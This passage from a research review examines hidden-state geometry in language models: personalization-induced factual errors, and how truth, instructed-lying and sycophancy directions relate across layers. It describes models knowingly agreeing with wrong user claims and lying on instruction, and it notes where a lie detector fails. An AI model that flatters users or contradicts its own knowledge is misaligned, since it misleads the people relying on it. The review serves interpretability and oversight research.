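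The full method always did best. But the trained probe with a random vector still beat the unsteered model in seven of the eight combinations tested, so choosing when to intervene mattered at least as much as the direction. These results don't support a special role for a factual direction, whether the random vector replaced only the soft correction or both corrections. In the first case, restoring h(x) would account for most of the remaining gain. In the second, even a random push helped when applied to the right questions.

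With RAG, factual scores fell steadily in all three models as the prompt included more of the user's chats, while mixed steering kept them roughly level. This is good evidence that adding more history lowers factual scores under RAG, but it also makes the prompt longer, so the drop could come from the added length as well as from information about the user.

In a further experiment, one language model taught another, which played a curious middle-school pupil. The pupil asked questions until satisfied and then answered the original question from the conversation. Pupils learned less from personalized teachers, and mixed steering raised the pupils' accuracy by 7.0% on average. But the teachers' instructions differed in more than personalization. The ordinary teacher was told to give a factual, detailed, step-by-step explanation, while the personalized teacher was told to give a concise answer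 based on the chat history. The shorter explanation or the missing request for facts could explain part of the loss.

### What the cosine compares

One piece of evidence for a distorted representation comes from comparing answers written with and without a user's history. Sun and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each factual question twice, once with chats retrieved from the history and once without. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over all the tokens of each answer and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. Hallucinated answers were less similar to their no-history counterparts than truthful answers were to theirs (p < 0.001).

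This cosine compares two answers that the model has already written, one with the user's history and one without. It doesn't involve a factual direction or the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The labels nearly guarantee the result, because if the answer without history is right, a truthful answer with history names the same person or place, and a hallucinated one names another. The model uses its final-layer states to choose its words, so the states should differ when the words do.

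The low p-value makes it unlikely that the drop in similarity is due to chance, but different wording is still a likely explanation. A better comparison would use pairs of answers to the same question, sampled without any user history, in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If those pairs differ just as much, the drop reflects the change of answer rather than anything specific to personalization.

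Even a cosine between h(x) and h(x, u) at the last prompt token would not show whether the user's history pushes the model away from the facts. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first of which is the factual readout, and h(x), the state without history, is (2, 10).

| Shift v_u | State with history | Cosine with the original state | Factual readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | (−1, 10) | 0.96 | −1 |
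| (0, −8) | (2, 2) | 0.83 | 2 |

The first shift reverses the factual readout while hardly changing the cosine between the two states, and the second changes the cosine more without changing the readout. The change in the readout depends on the shift's projection onto the factual direction, which the cosine does not measure.

*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in real models. In dialogue, plain cosine similarity missed differences between personas that a linear probe could recover from the same hidden states. The paper recommends projecting the states onto a subspace fitted to the task.

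### What the probe may have learned

The probe's two classes differ in question type as well as in the effect of the history. The harmful cases are encyclopaedic questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The beneficial cases are questions from LongMemEval about a user's own past, which often contain words such as "I" or "my". A probe could therefore separate the classes by question type, without detecting any conflict between history and fact.

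Mixed steering would still work well on this benchmark in that case, because it would switch the history off for encyclopaedic questions and leave it on for personal ones. It would fail on factual questions where the history helps, or on personal questions where the history misleads.

Wording has accounted for high probe accuracy before. In 2024, another team predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat-13B with 91–98% accuracy. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a simple classifier that counted short sequences of words and letters in the conversations, without using a language model, predicted the same attributes almost as well. The model may still represent these attributes, but the high accuracies do not establish that it does.

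*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compares methods for deciding which of two memory systems should handle a question. A small text classifier given only the question beat every method based on the larger model's output probabilities. PFQABench needs the same question-only baseline. A fairer task for the probe would also use only factual questions, and require it to separate those the model gets wrong because of a user's history from those it still answers correctly.

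Sun and colleagues' probe was close to chance in early layers and became accurate only in the middle ones. If the probe reads the end of the prompt, we would expect this pattern for any property of the question, including its type, because the last token has to collect information about the question through attention.

### A prompt that asks for the history

All four personalization methods used prompts with an instruction to answer from the chats or a summary of them. The RAG prompt, for example, called for an answer "based on the relevant chat history". A model that searches the chats for a film director's birthplace is therefore following its instructions. The word "relevant" could be read as permission to ignore the chats, but no prompt included an instruction to use general knowledge if the chats did not help.

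Adding a one-sentence instruction can change a model's behaviour considerably. For each of 50 invented users, Deng trained a small set of additional weights for a language model on that user's chats. When asked about things a user had never mentioned, the models correctly said so only 8.7% of the time. Adding an instruction to admit when a subject had not come up raised this to 53.3%. Sun and colleagues maintain that the errors come from the representations rather than from surface effects of the prompt, but they did not vary the instruction.

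Unrelated text in the prompt might also push a model away from the facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted facts the models had memorised. Rephrasing the question or adding unrelated prose could substantially change how much a model relied on its memory. Experiments on a user's history should therefore compare it with neutral text of the same length, as well as with no text.

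Hard steering does not show which of these explanations is correct. It restores h(x), the state the model would have had if the prompt had left out the history, the instruction to use it and the extra text. The correct answers then return, so something in that added material caused the errors. But they would also return if v_u were at a right angle to every factual direction and the model had copied a name from the chats.

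### The evidence in favour of overlap

Several of the findings are consistent with overlapping directions. The user's history changed the probability of the correct answer inside the model, in opposite directions for spoiled factual questions and for personal ones. This change was largest in the layers where the probe was most accurate and soft steering worked best. The learned steering vector beat a random one in all eight comparisons. Sun and colleagues take this agreement between methods as support for entanglement in the late layers.

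The model also selects its words in late layers, starting at layer 17 in Chen and colleagues' sycophancy tests on the same Llama model. By layer 25, v_u may contain little more than the difference between the two answers the model is about to give. That difference would affect both perplexities and probe results, and removing it would restore the original answer. Showing that the history disturbs the model's knowledge before the model selects an answer would require measuring the shift in earlier layers.

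### Knowing the right choice and making the wrong one

A history can also mislead a model that still represents the right choice. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, studied stored preferences that a model should sometimes ignore. For example, a taste for jokes should not affect a letter to a court. When they asked Gemma-4-31B-it only whether each preference applied, it correctly rejected 99% of those that did not. When they asked it to write the reply, the same preferences strongly influenced the text, with average leakage of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

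When the task was to write a reply, a linear probe could still detect from the hidden states whether a preference applied. In Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, its AUROC was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and late layers. A probe trained on hidden states from when the model was only judging preferences also worked when the model was preparing to write, so the relevant direction had not changed.

Jang and colleagues then had the models label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" and used the difference between the two labels' log probabilities as a score. They compared three prompts, which asked for the labels alone, the labels and a fixed phrase, or the labels and a personalized reply. In Ministral-3-8B-Instruct on one benchmark, asking for a reply after the labels moved the average score towards "Apply" by 3.03, compared with 0.11 for the fixed phrase. The score's AUROC fell by 0.048, less than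 the noise margin of 0.086.

Because the shift was common to all readouts, it preserved the ranking, but the fixed threshold no longer worked. Subtracting a constant, estimated on separate examples, from the score raised this model's rejection rate for unsuitable preferences from 15% to 71%.

The same mechanism could apply to factual questions. A history, or an instruction to use it, might make the model more likely to answer from the chats while its knowledge of the facts stays readable. If so, the remedy would be to change the threshold for using the history rather than to separate two directions. However, these results concern whether a preference suits an occasion, not whether a statement is true, so they only make this explanation plausible.

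*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, offers attention as an explanation. The memory systems it examined retrieved old chats even when they were irrelevant to the question, and the models attended to them too much. That would produce errors even without any overlap between stored directions, because the model would be using irrelevant text in the prompt.

### What a personalization shift contains

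In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues found that the geometry of vectors for user traits predicted how those vectors would change a chat model's refusals. Sun and colleagues make no comparable prediction for factual errors.

*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured personalization shifts at the last prompt token, before decoding. For each user, the researchers averaged the hidden states for that user's queries with and without relevant personal information, then subtracted one average from the other. The shifts varied mostly along a few directions. In a task on writing titles for scholarly papers, four dimensions captured 80% of the variation between users, although capturing 95% required 203. All users also shared part of the shift.

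The part of the shift common to all the personalized prompts may have little to do with any individual. It could partly reflect that every personalized prompt was longer and contained personal material. If this common shift did lie along a factual direction, it would flip only questions with a small margin, so predicting errors would require the original readout as well as the shift.

The meaning of a shift also depends on what the researcher subtracts. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, recorded how sentences such as "I can't stand jazz music" changed activations in the late layers of two Qwen3.5 models, then added the stored change in a later conversation that did not contain the sentence. Subtracting the state for the opposite sentence cancelled the topic and kept the attitude, so replies moved away from jazz. When Jumle instead subtracted the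 state with no sentence, the stored vector mostly carried the topic, and replies on average moved towards the disliked thing.

Sun and colleagues' shift is of this second kind, because h(x) contains no history. A large v_u may therefore reflect only that the prompt mentions jazz, or film directors. Unlike Jumle's stored vectors, v_u is specific to the question, so it can include information that averaging over questions would lose. That difference matters for facts, because with Jumle's stored vectors the models used a fact about the user properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96–98% when the fact was in the prompt.

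Framing the same facts differently changes the direction too. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 8B facts either as stored memories or as a plain block of context. For each frame, they extracted a direction from late-layer activations by comparing prompts with and without the facts. The cosine between the two directions was 0.736, while estimates of one direction from two halves of its data had a cosine of 0.942. Correcting for noise would raise 0.736 only to about 0.76, so the directions were similar but distinct.

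Despite their high cosine, the memory and plain-context directions had very different effects. Mao and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the supplied answer on questions where the supplied facts contradicted what it had learned in training. Adding the memory direction changed this preference by −2.30 on memory prompts and by +1.02 on plain-context prompts. Adding the plain-context direction changed it by −0.02 on memory prompts and by +0.32 on plain-context prompts. Two directions can therefore have a high cosine and opposite effects, so evidence from a cosine between v_u and a factual direction would need support from a steering test.

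### Does more context mean more drift and more errors?

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, claim that hallucinations increase as added context moves the hidden state away from its starting point. They took questions from TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, and added text snippets over 15 rounds. One series of snippets was relevant but partly wrong, and the other was irrelevant. Each round, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the last token's final-layer state and the state without added context.

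Not every model's distances increase with its errors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with relevant snippets, the distance fell from 0.155 to 0.115 between rounds 1 and 15, while the measured hallucination rate rose from 86% to 90%. With irrelevant snippets, the distance fell from 0.139 to 0.067 over the same rounds, and the rate rose from 90% to 100%. In Llama3-8B with relevant snippets, the distance peaked in round 3 and then declined.

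The hallucination rates are also unreliable. An answer counted as hallucinated if it failed any of three automatic checks, one of which flagged any name or number that wasn't in the reference answers. With relevant snippets, 78–90% of answers already failed in the first round. The published results for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are also identical on all ten measures at rounds 7 and 15, which is very unlikely for two different models and suggests an error in the data.

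After the first snippet, the irrelevant text used as a control had moved the hidden state further than relevant text in five of the six models. A large shift therefore doesn't indicate that a model has absorbed personal or even relevant information.

### The missing test

A direct test of overlap would ask whether v_u points away from the truth on the questions that a history spoils, and whether knowing this helps to predict the errors. It could run as follows:

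1. Fit the direction on separate questions, with no user history in the prompts. At the last prompt token, the natural choice is a correctness direction. A factual direction fitted on statements can serve as a second candidate if it also works at that token.
2. Keep only the PFQABench questions that the model answers correctly without a history, and record which of them it gets wrong with one.
3. Choose the layer using half of the users, and run the test on the other half.
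4. Compute the projection v_u · f at the last prompt token, where f is the fitted direction scaled to length 1.
5. Repeat the measurement with another user's history, with neutral text of the same length, and with an instruction that allows the model to ignore the history.
6. Predict the errors of new users from the wording of the prompt, from the length of v_u and from a plain probe on h(x, u). Then add the projection and see whether the AUROC rises.

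Two studies from November 2026 contain most of the design needed to test this. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses the cosine between two directions to predict how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. It selects the layer using one half of the data, takes the shared direction from other subject areas, and removes the effect of similar wording in a further analysis. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 13 conditions that vary a user profile and a preceding conversation separately. One condition uses a 32,000-token technical conversation with no user identity to isolate the effect of length.

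The comparison with a plain probe in step 6 is the hardest test to pass. The projection equals h(x, u) · f − h(x) · f. A linear probe on h(x, u) can learn the first term but has no access to the second, which is the readout without the user's history. A probe trained on both states with unlimited data could learn the whole expression. The projection would then have only a practical advantage, since f requires no examples of personalization errors and might carry over to new users and new kinds of history.

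PFQABench may be too small to reveal a modest gain. Llama with PAG answered only 43 of the 250 factual test questions correctly, which leaves few successes to compare with the errors.

Even if the overlap predicts the errors, it may not cause them. To test this, a researcher could remove only the part of the shift v_u that lies along f, replacing h(x, u) with h(x, u) − (v_u · f)f, and compare the result with removing an equally long part of v_u in another direction. If the overlap causes the errors, this small correction should restore most of the answers that hard steering does, and the model should still be able to use the history for personal questions. If the answers stay wrong, the history must be acting mainly along other directions.

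## How do the directions for truth, lying and agreeing with a user relate?

Researchers have measured the angles between the directions for truth, lying and sycophancy, although Sun and colleagues did not measure the angle between a personalization shift and a factual direction. The measured cosines range from below zero to 0.99. Much of this spread arises because each study defines "sycophancy direction" differently. The overlap can also change from layer to layer, as the hidden states first reflect whether a claim is true and later reflect the answer the model is about to give.

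### Agreeing with a right claim and with a wrong one

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Genuine agreement is when the model agrees with a user's correct claim, such as 18 − 12 = 6, and sycophantic agreement is when it agrees with an incorrect one, such as 18 − 12 = 5. Sycophantic praise is when the model flatters the user, whether or not the user is right. The researchers mainly tested Qwen3-30B-Instruct. To rule out cases where the model simply didn't know the answer, they kept only questions on which it clearly favoured the right answer and gave it in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the user stated no opinion.

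The study used the hidden state at the end of the finished reply, so its results do not cover prediction before decoding. For each behaviour, it computed difference-of-means directions on nine datasets and took the leading direction of the nine. The cosine between the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and partly recovered from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B, showed the same pattern. The paper gives no chance baseline for the cosines, but chance could hardly explain such a large fall.

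A simple model can. Suppose that agreeing with the user moves the hidden state by a along one direction and disagreeing moves it by −a. A true reply moves it by t along a second, perpendicular direction, and a false reply by −t. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to (a, t) and the direction for sycophantic agreement to (a, −t). Their cosine is

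(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

In early layers, where truth has little effect on the hidden state, t is near zero and the cosine is near 1. Once t reaches 93% of a, the cosine is 0.07. The split may therefore appear only because the truth of the reply becomes readable in those layers. Sycophantic agreement would then be a combination of agreement and falsehood, without a separate direction of its own. Vennemeyer and colleagues regard the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty as an open question.

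Steering shows that the directions affect behaviour separately. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement raised the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers of Qwen3-30B, while the largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The effect was much weaker on 2,451 harder prompts about common misconceptions. Before steering, 49.8% of all the model's answers to these prompts agreed with a false claim by the user. Steering eight times as strongly changed this share only to 52.7% in one direction and 45.3% in the other.

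### Truth and sycophancy in single attention heads

Each attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in these separate outputs in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their dialogues, the model answers a question correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" A logistic-regression probe on each head separates dialogues in which the model gives in from those in which it keeps its answer.

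They compared the weights of these probes with a truthful direction that earlier work derived from single questions without pushback. The cosine averaged −0.22 across heads, with a spread of 0.12, and 32% of the 32 most accurate heads were the same for both concepts. There is no chance baseline for either figure. Still, random directions would give positive and negative cosines equally often, so a clearly negative average suggests a modest but real relationship.

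The minus sign is easy to misread because it depends on how each direction is defined. The sycophancy probe gives high scores to dialogues in which the model abandons a right answer, and a truthful direction normally gives high scores to true answers. We would therefore expect a negative cosine if giving in looked slightly like saying something false. Genadi and colleagues instead describe the heads as encoding opposing or independent components. If they had defined the sycophancy direction as resistance to pressure, the same data would have given +0.22.

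The two directions also had different effects in Gemma-3-4B. Steering along the truthful direction made answers more accurate both before and after pushback, but hardly changed the share of right answers that the model gave up after pushback. Steering against the sycophancy direction reduced that share from 40.7% to 34.4%, while steering along random directions in the heads raised it to 45.1%. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering against the sycophancy direction reduced the share from 51.7% to 25.0%, but random directions also reduced it, to 42.7%, so about a third of the improvement may be unrelated to sycophancy.

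### Wrong users and false statements

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports much more overlap between the sycophancy and lying directions. The sycophancy direction comes from prompts in which a user states an answer and asks, "Am I correct?" It is the difference between the average hidden states at the last prompt token for wrong and right user claims. The lying direction is calculated the same way from false and true statements that the model has to judge. Neither label depends on what the model then writes, so both directions separate prompts with false claims from prompts with true ones, and considerable overlap is expected.

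The table gives the cosines in late layers. The threshold is the value that only 5% of 500 label shuffles exceeded.

| Model | Cosine | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.728 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.664 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.593 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.519 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.469 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.437 | 0.38 |

All six cosines pass their thresholds, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B only barely does. Its threshold of 0.38 is about 24 times 1/√d, the typical cosine of two random directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, so using 1/√d as the baseline would have made the result look far stronger than it is.

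A larger cosine did not mean better transfer. A probe trained on the user claims detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the highest cosine.

Pandey also measured how strongly each attention head responds to the two contrasts, using the length of the difference between what the head adds for wrong claims and what it adds for right ones. In a model with N heads, the top √N heads for each task would have about one head in common by chance. Across twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same, including 13 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B and 21 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Unrelated tasks on sentiment and topic also shared more top heads with sycophancy than chance predicts, but fewer than lying did.

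A head can respond to both tasks without controlling both answers. In a stricter test, Pandey replaced the output of one head at a time and ranked the heads by their effect on the answer. Of the top 15 heads for each task, 10 were the same in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The same head can also write in different directions for different tasks. When users expressed opinions on questions without a factual answer, many of the same heads responded, but the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the one for factual questions was below 0.14.

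The title claims that sycophantic models register the user's error and agree anyway. Qwen3-8B is good evidence for this, because it agreed with every wrong claim in a test set even though its hidden states distinguished wrong claims from right ones. Removing the sycophancy direction from the hidden states also made other models agree more, with sycophantic agreement rising from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. That result makes sense if the direction carries the information that the user is wrong, which the model needs to object.

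The evidence from silencing the common heads is less consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing them raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. But if the model relied on these heads to recognise false statements, silencing them should have reduced its accuracy, unless other parts carry the same information. In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing them lowered sycophantic agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy was 50% before and after, which is no better than guessing if half the statements are true.

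Training can change sycophantic behaviour without removing the internal signal. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B differ in their later training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. A detector that measured this structure would therefore give nearly the same result for a model that often gives in to the user as for one that rarely does.

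### Three reasons for agreeing

Sycophancy may take several forms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had Gemma-2-9B play a character in 948 social situations. In one, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. Three system prompts described characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and a fourth described a balanced, honest person. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token for each agreeable character and subtracted the state for the honest one. They then used principal angles to compare the 50 main dimensions of each set of shifts, and counted a dimension as common to two sets if the cosine of the angle exceeded 0.9.

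| Reasons for agreeing | Common dimensions, out of 50 | Cosine of average shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and avoiding conflict | 17 | 0.871 |
| Warmth and winning approval | 13 | 0.746 |
| Winning approval and avoiding conflict | 8 | 0.630 |

These values are for layer 18, where the three forms were furthest apart. They have no chance baseline, and using the same honest character in all three subtractions probably inflates them.

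A classifier separated the three forms perfectly, but their system prompts also used different words. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 scenarios without character descriptions, in which the situation created the pressure to agree. A new probe separated the three forms with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each form had its own kind of situation, such as a hostile colleague for avoiding conflict, so the probe may have recognised the situation. The average directions from the two settings had cosines of 0.08 to 0.12, much lower than the cosines between different forms in the table. The choice of examples evidently affected the geometry at least as much as the supposed reason for agreeing. Few of the situations involve a checkable fact, so the study provides little evidence about how sycophancy relates to a factual direction.

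### A factual direction that turns from layer to layer

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed the factual direction through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and repeated the work in two other small models. The main experiment compares honest answers with instructed lies:

1. Ask the model whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" are true or false. Use an ordinary system prompt in one condition and an instruction to lie, in 156 different wordings, in the other.
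2. Keep only the cases in which the model follows its instructions.
3. In each condition and at each layer, subtract the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The labels refer to the statements, so a true statement stays in the "true" class even when the model calls it false.
4. Compute the cosine between the honest and the lying direction at each layer.

In the earliest layers, the hidden states are largely the same whether the model is instructed to be honest or to lie. True and false statements then form separate clusters, and the factual directions under the two instructions are almost parallel. From about layer 9, the lying direction turns away from the honest one, passing through a right angle and ending up nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues describe this as two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow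 the instruction.

The formula for the two kinds of agreement gives the same pattern. Let a be the strength of a signal for the truth of the statement and b the strength of a perpendicular signal for the answer the model is about to give. An honest model calls true statements true, so its factual direction is (a, b). A lying model calls them false, so its direction is (a, −b). The cosine is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

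| Answer signal relative to truth signal (b/a) | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.8 |

The original truth signal could keep its direction while a growing answer signal outweighs it. We cannot distinguish this from a true rotation from the cosine alone, and the difference matters for reading the suppressed fact from a late layer.

Yang and colleagues measure the turn as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, which can range from 0 to 2. They shuffled the truth labels 10,000 times to estimate how large a drop would occur by chance.

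| Task | Average drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Left and right from another viewpoint | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

If the cosine starts at 1, an average drop of 1.447 takes it to about −0.45, which is an angle of 117 degrees. "Nearly opposite" therefore describes the clearest cases better than the average case.

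In the second task, which has nothing to do with truth, the prompt places a plant on Alice's left and asks on which side Bob, who sits facing her, sees it. The direction for left and right turned about as much as the factual direction did when the model was told to lie. Turning therefore seems to accompany any task in which the model has to convert one answer into another, so it doesn't prove deception.

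For sycophancy, the system prompt told the model to agree with the user, who always stated the wrong opinion. Yang and colleagues report the same two stages, with a late direction nearly opposite to the honest one. But shuffled labels produced a drop at least as large 63% of the time. The measure is always the largest drop, so noise alone can give a high value.

Another weakness of the sycophancy prompts is that the user is always wrong, and so says "True" about every false statement and "False" about every true one, whereas the honest prompts contain no opinion. The sycophancy direction may therefore partly separate prompts by which word the user said. Overall, the case that the factual direction turns is good for instructed lies and much weaker for sycophancy.

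### Do the same heads cause the turn and the lie?

Yang and colleagues looked for what produces the turn using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with their average outputs in lying runs. Most heads had little effect on the answer when patched alone. The few with a large effect were mainly in layers 13 to 15, close to where a user's opinion took effect in Chen and colleagues' tests on the same model.

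The researchers then patched the most influential heads together, up to 30 at a time. As they added heads, the answers shifted further towards the lie and the factual direction turned further from the honest one. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

Yang and colleagues say the results suggest that the turn and the lie have a common cause, but do not directly establish that the turn causes the lie. For example, the heads might carry the instruction to lie to the token where the model forms its answer, and the turn might merely reflect the resulting answer. A direct test would undo the turn, leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged and check whether the model became honest again.

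### The hallucination control

The researchers used hallucination as the negative control, a case in which they expected no transformation. They gave the model no instruction to alter its answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers and called the question known if at least eight were right and unknown if at least eight were wrong. They then compared the factual directions for the two groups.

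True and false statements were less clearly separated in the unknown group. In two-dimensional plots of the late layers, the hidden states formed curves rather than two clusters along a line. The group therefore had no well-defined single factual direction, and the cosine between the groups' directions was less informative than it was for lying. Yang and colleagues infer that lying transforms a stable representation of a fact, whereas hallucination reflects an unstable or incomplete one.

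The control also showed a drop, of 0.881, which was smaller than the others but clearly larger than the drop with shuffled labels. The way the questions were selected may explain this. In the unknown group, the model usually calls true statements false and false ones true, as it does when told to lie. The answer signal in late layers should therefore point the opposite way from the one in the known group, even if no truth signal came before it. If so, an overridden fact and a missing one differ mainly in the earlier layers, where only the overridden fact leaves a clear separation between true and false.

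The unknown group may also contain few real gaps in knowledge. A model that picked "true" or "false" at random would be wrong in at least eight of ten attempts only 5.5% of the time, so most questions it guessed on would fall into neither group. The questions left in the unknown group are largely ones the model consistently gets wrong, perhaps because it has learned a misconception, so the results may not apply to hallucinations that change from one attempt to the next.

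### Why the reported cosines differ

| Study | Directions compared | Hidden states | Cosine | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Genuine and sycophantic agreement | Residual stream, end of the reply | 0.99 early, 0.07 by layer 25 | None |
| Genadi and colleagues | Truthful answers and giving in to doubt | Single attention heads | −0.22 on average | None |
| Pandey | Wrong user claims and false statements | Residual stream, last prompt token, late layers | 0.44 to 0.73 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
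| Jain and colleagues | Three reasons for agreeing | Residual stream, last prompt token, layer 18 | 0.63 to 0.87 | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Truth under honest and lying prompts | Residual stream, one token, all layers | Near 1, then negative | Shuffled labels, for the drop only |

Pandey's sycophancy direction and that of Genadi and colleagues have the same name but almost opposite roles. Pandey's direction indicates that the user is wrong, and removing it makes models agree more. Genadi and colleagues' direction indicates that the model is giving in, and adding it makes models give in more. This difference may help explain why truth probes mostly failed on sycophantic lies in Ying and colleagues' tests, where the label depended on whether the model had dropped its own answer.

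The choice of layer can matter just as much. Using the same replies, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions were nearly identical at layer 5 and nearly independent at layer 25.

Cosines for single heads are not comparable with cosines for the residual stream, which adds the heads' outputs together. Suppose one head outputs (3, 0) for both truth and sycophancy, while another outputs (0, 1) for truth and (0, −1) for sycophancy. The cosines within the heads are 1 and −1, which average 0. The summed vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8 because the first head's vectors are longer and contribute more to the sums.

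The measured overlap also depends on the extraction method. Pandey reports that the weights of full logistic-regression probes for sycophancy and lying had a cosine of only about 0.1, far below the values for differences of means. Pandey also attributes the low overlap in Genadi and colleagues' study to differences in prompt format, and says the new study avoids this problem by using identical templates for both tasks. But the templates listed for the two tasks are different, so format may have influenced the results of both studies.

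### What a detector of overridden facts would miss

These studies suggest that a detector could catch a model contradicting its own knowledge by checking whether the middle layers represent a statement as true while the late layers prepare the answer "false". Yang and colleagues built a simple version that tracks a hidden state through the layers along three directions. It distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77% when the instructions to lie used new wording, and to 68% when the model played roles with a motive to mislead, such as a salesperson.

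The method works only if the model has retrieved a fact and then overridden it. If the fact is missing, the middle layers contain nothing for the late layers to contradict, and the detector may miss a hallucination. The absence of a flag is therefore no evidence that an answer is true. The detector can also flag an answer that isn't a lie, because answering from Bob's viewpoint reverses a direction too.

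The weak separation in the hallucination control also cannot simply replace the missing signal, because it describes a group of statements. A single hidden state between the two clusters could belong to an unknown fact or to a known one near the boundary.

Errors caused by a user's history may be easier to catch in this way than other hallucinations. Sun and colleagues restored many right answers by removing the effect of the history, so the model could evidently produce those facts. If the history overrides them in the late layers, the middle layers should still separate true from false. If the history prevents the model from retrieving them at all, the hidden states may look the same as those for a fact the model never learned.

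## Can a hallucination be predicted before the first word of the answer?

Hallucinations can be predicted to some extent before the answer begins. A probe on the prompt's hidden states can rank questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong, with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on questions like those in the probe's training data. The ranking often gets worse on new subjects, and much of its accuracy may come from the topic or difficulty of the question. Many of the highest published figures come from detectors that use the finished answer, so they don't show how well hallucinations can be predicted in advance.

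### What each method reads

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predict from the last prompt token whether the model will answer a question correctly. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) does the same for programs the model has not yet written. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) use the article the model has to summarise to predict how unfaithful its summary will be. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) also stop at the last prompt token, but their score requires knowing the right interpretation of the prompt.

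The other methods use text that already contains an answer. Armstrong and colleagues attach a candidate answer to the question. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) uses right and wrong answers that come with the datasets. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) and *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) score answers the model has just written. *Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Mir, 2025) scores finished statements.

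| Study | Reads | Labels or references | Geometric quantity | Scores single cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Last prompt token | Other questions marked right or wrong | Projection on a difference of means | Yes |
| Di Cicco | Last prompt token | Other tasks marked passed or failed | Projection on a probe | Yes |
| Suresh and colleagues | All prompt tokens | Other summaries scored by a second model | Strength of learned concept directions | Yes |
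| Bhatia and colleagues | Last prompt token | The right interpretation of this prompt | Cosines with word vectors | Yes, but the main result may use groups |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Last token of a candidate answer | 50 questions with right and wrong answers | Projection on a difference of means | Yes |
| Lee, Seo and Lim | Last token of a supplied answer | Other answers marked right or wrong | Projection on a difference of means or a probe | Yes |
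| Hu and colleagues | Every answer token | Other answers marked right or wrong | Projection on a subspace | Yes |
| Alansari and colleagues | Every answer token | Other answers marked by GPT-4o | Cosine and distance between layers | Yes |
| Mir | A whole finished statement | Marked statements and an outside text encoder | Cosine with the encoder's vector | Yes |

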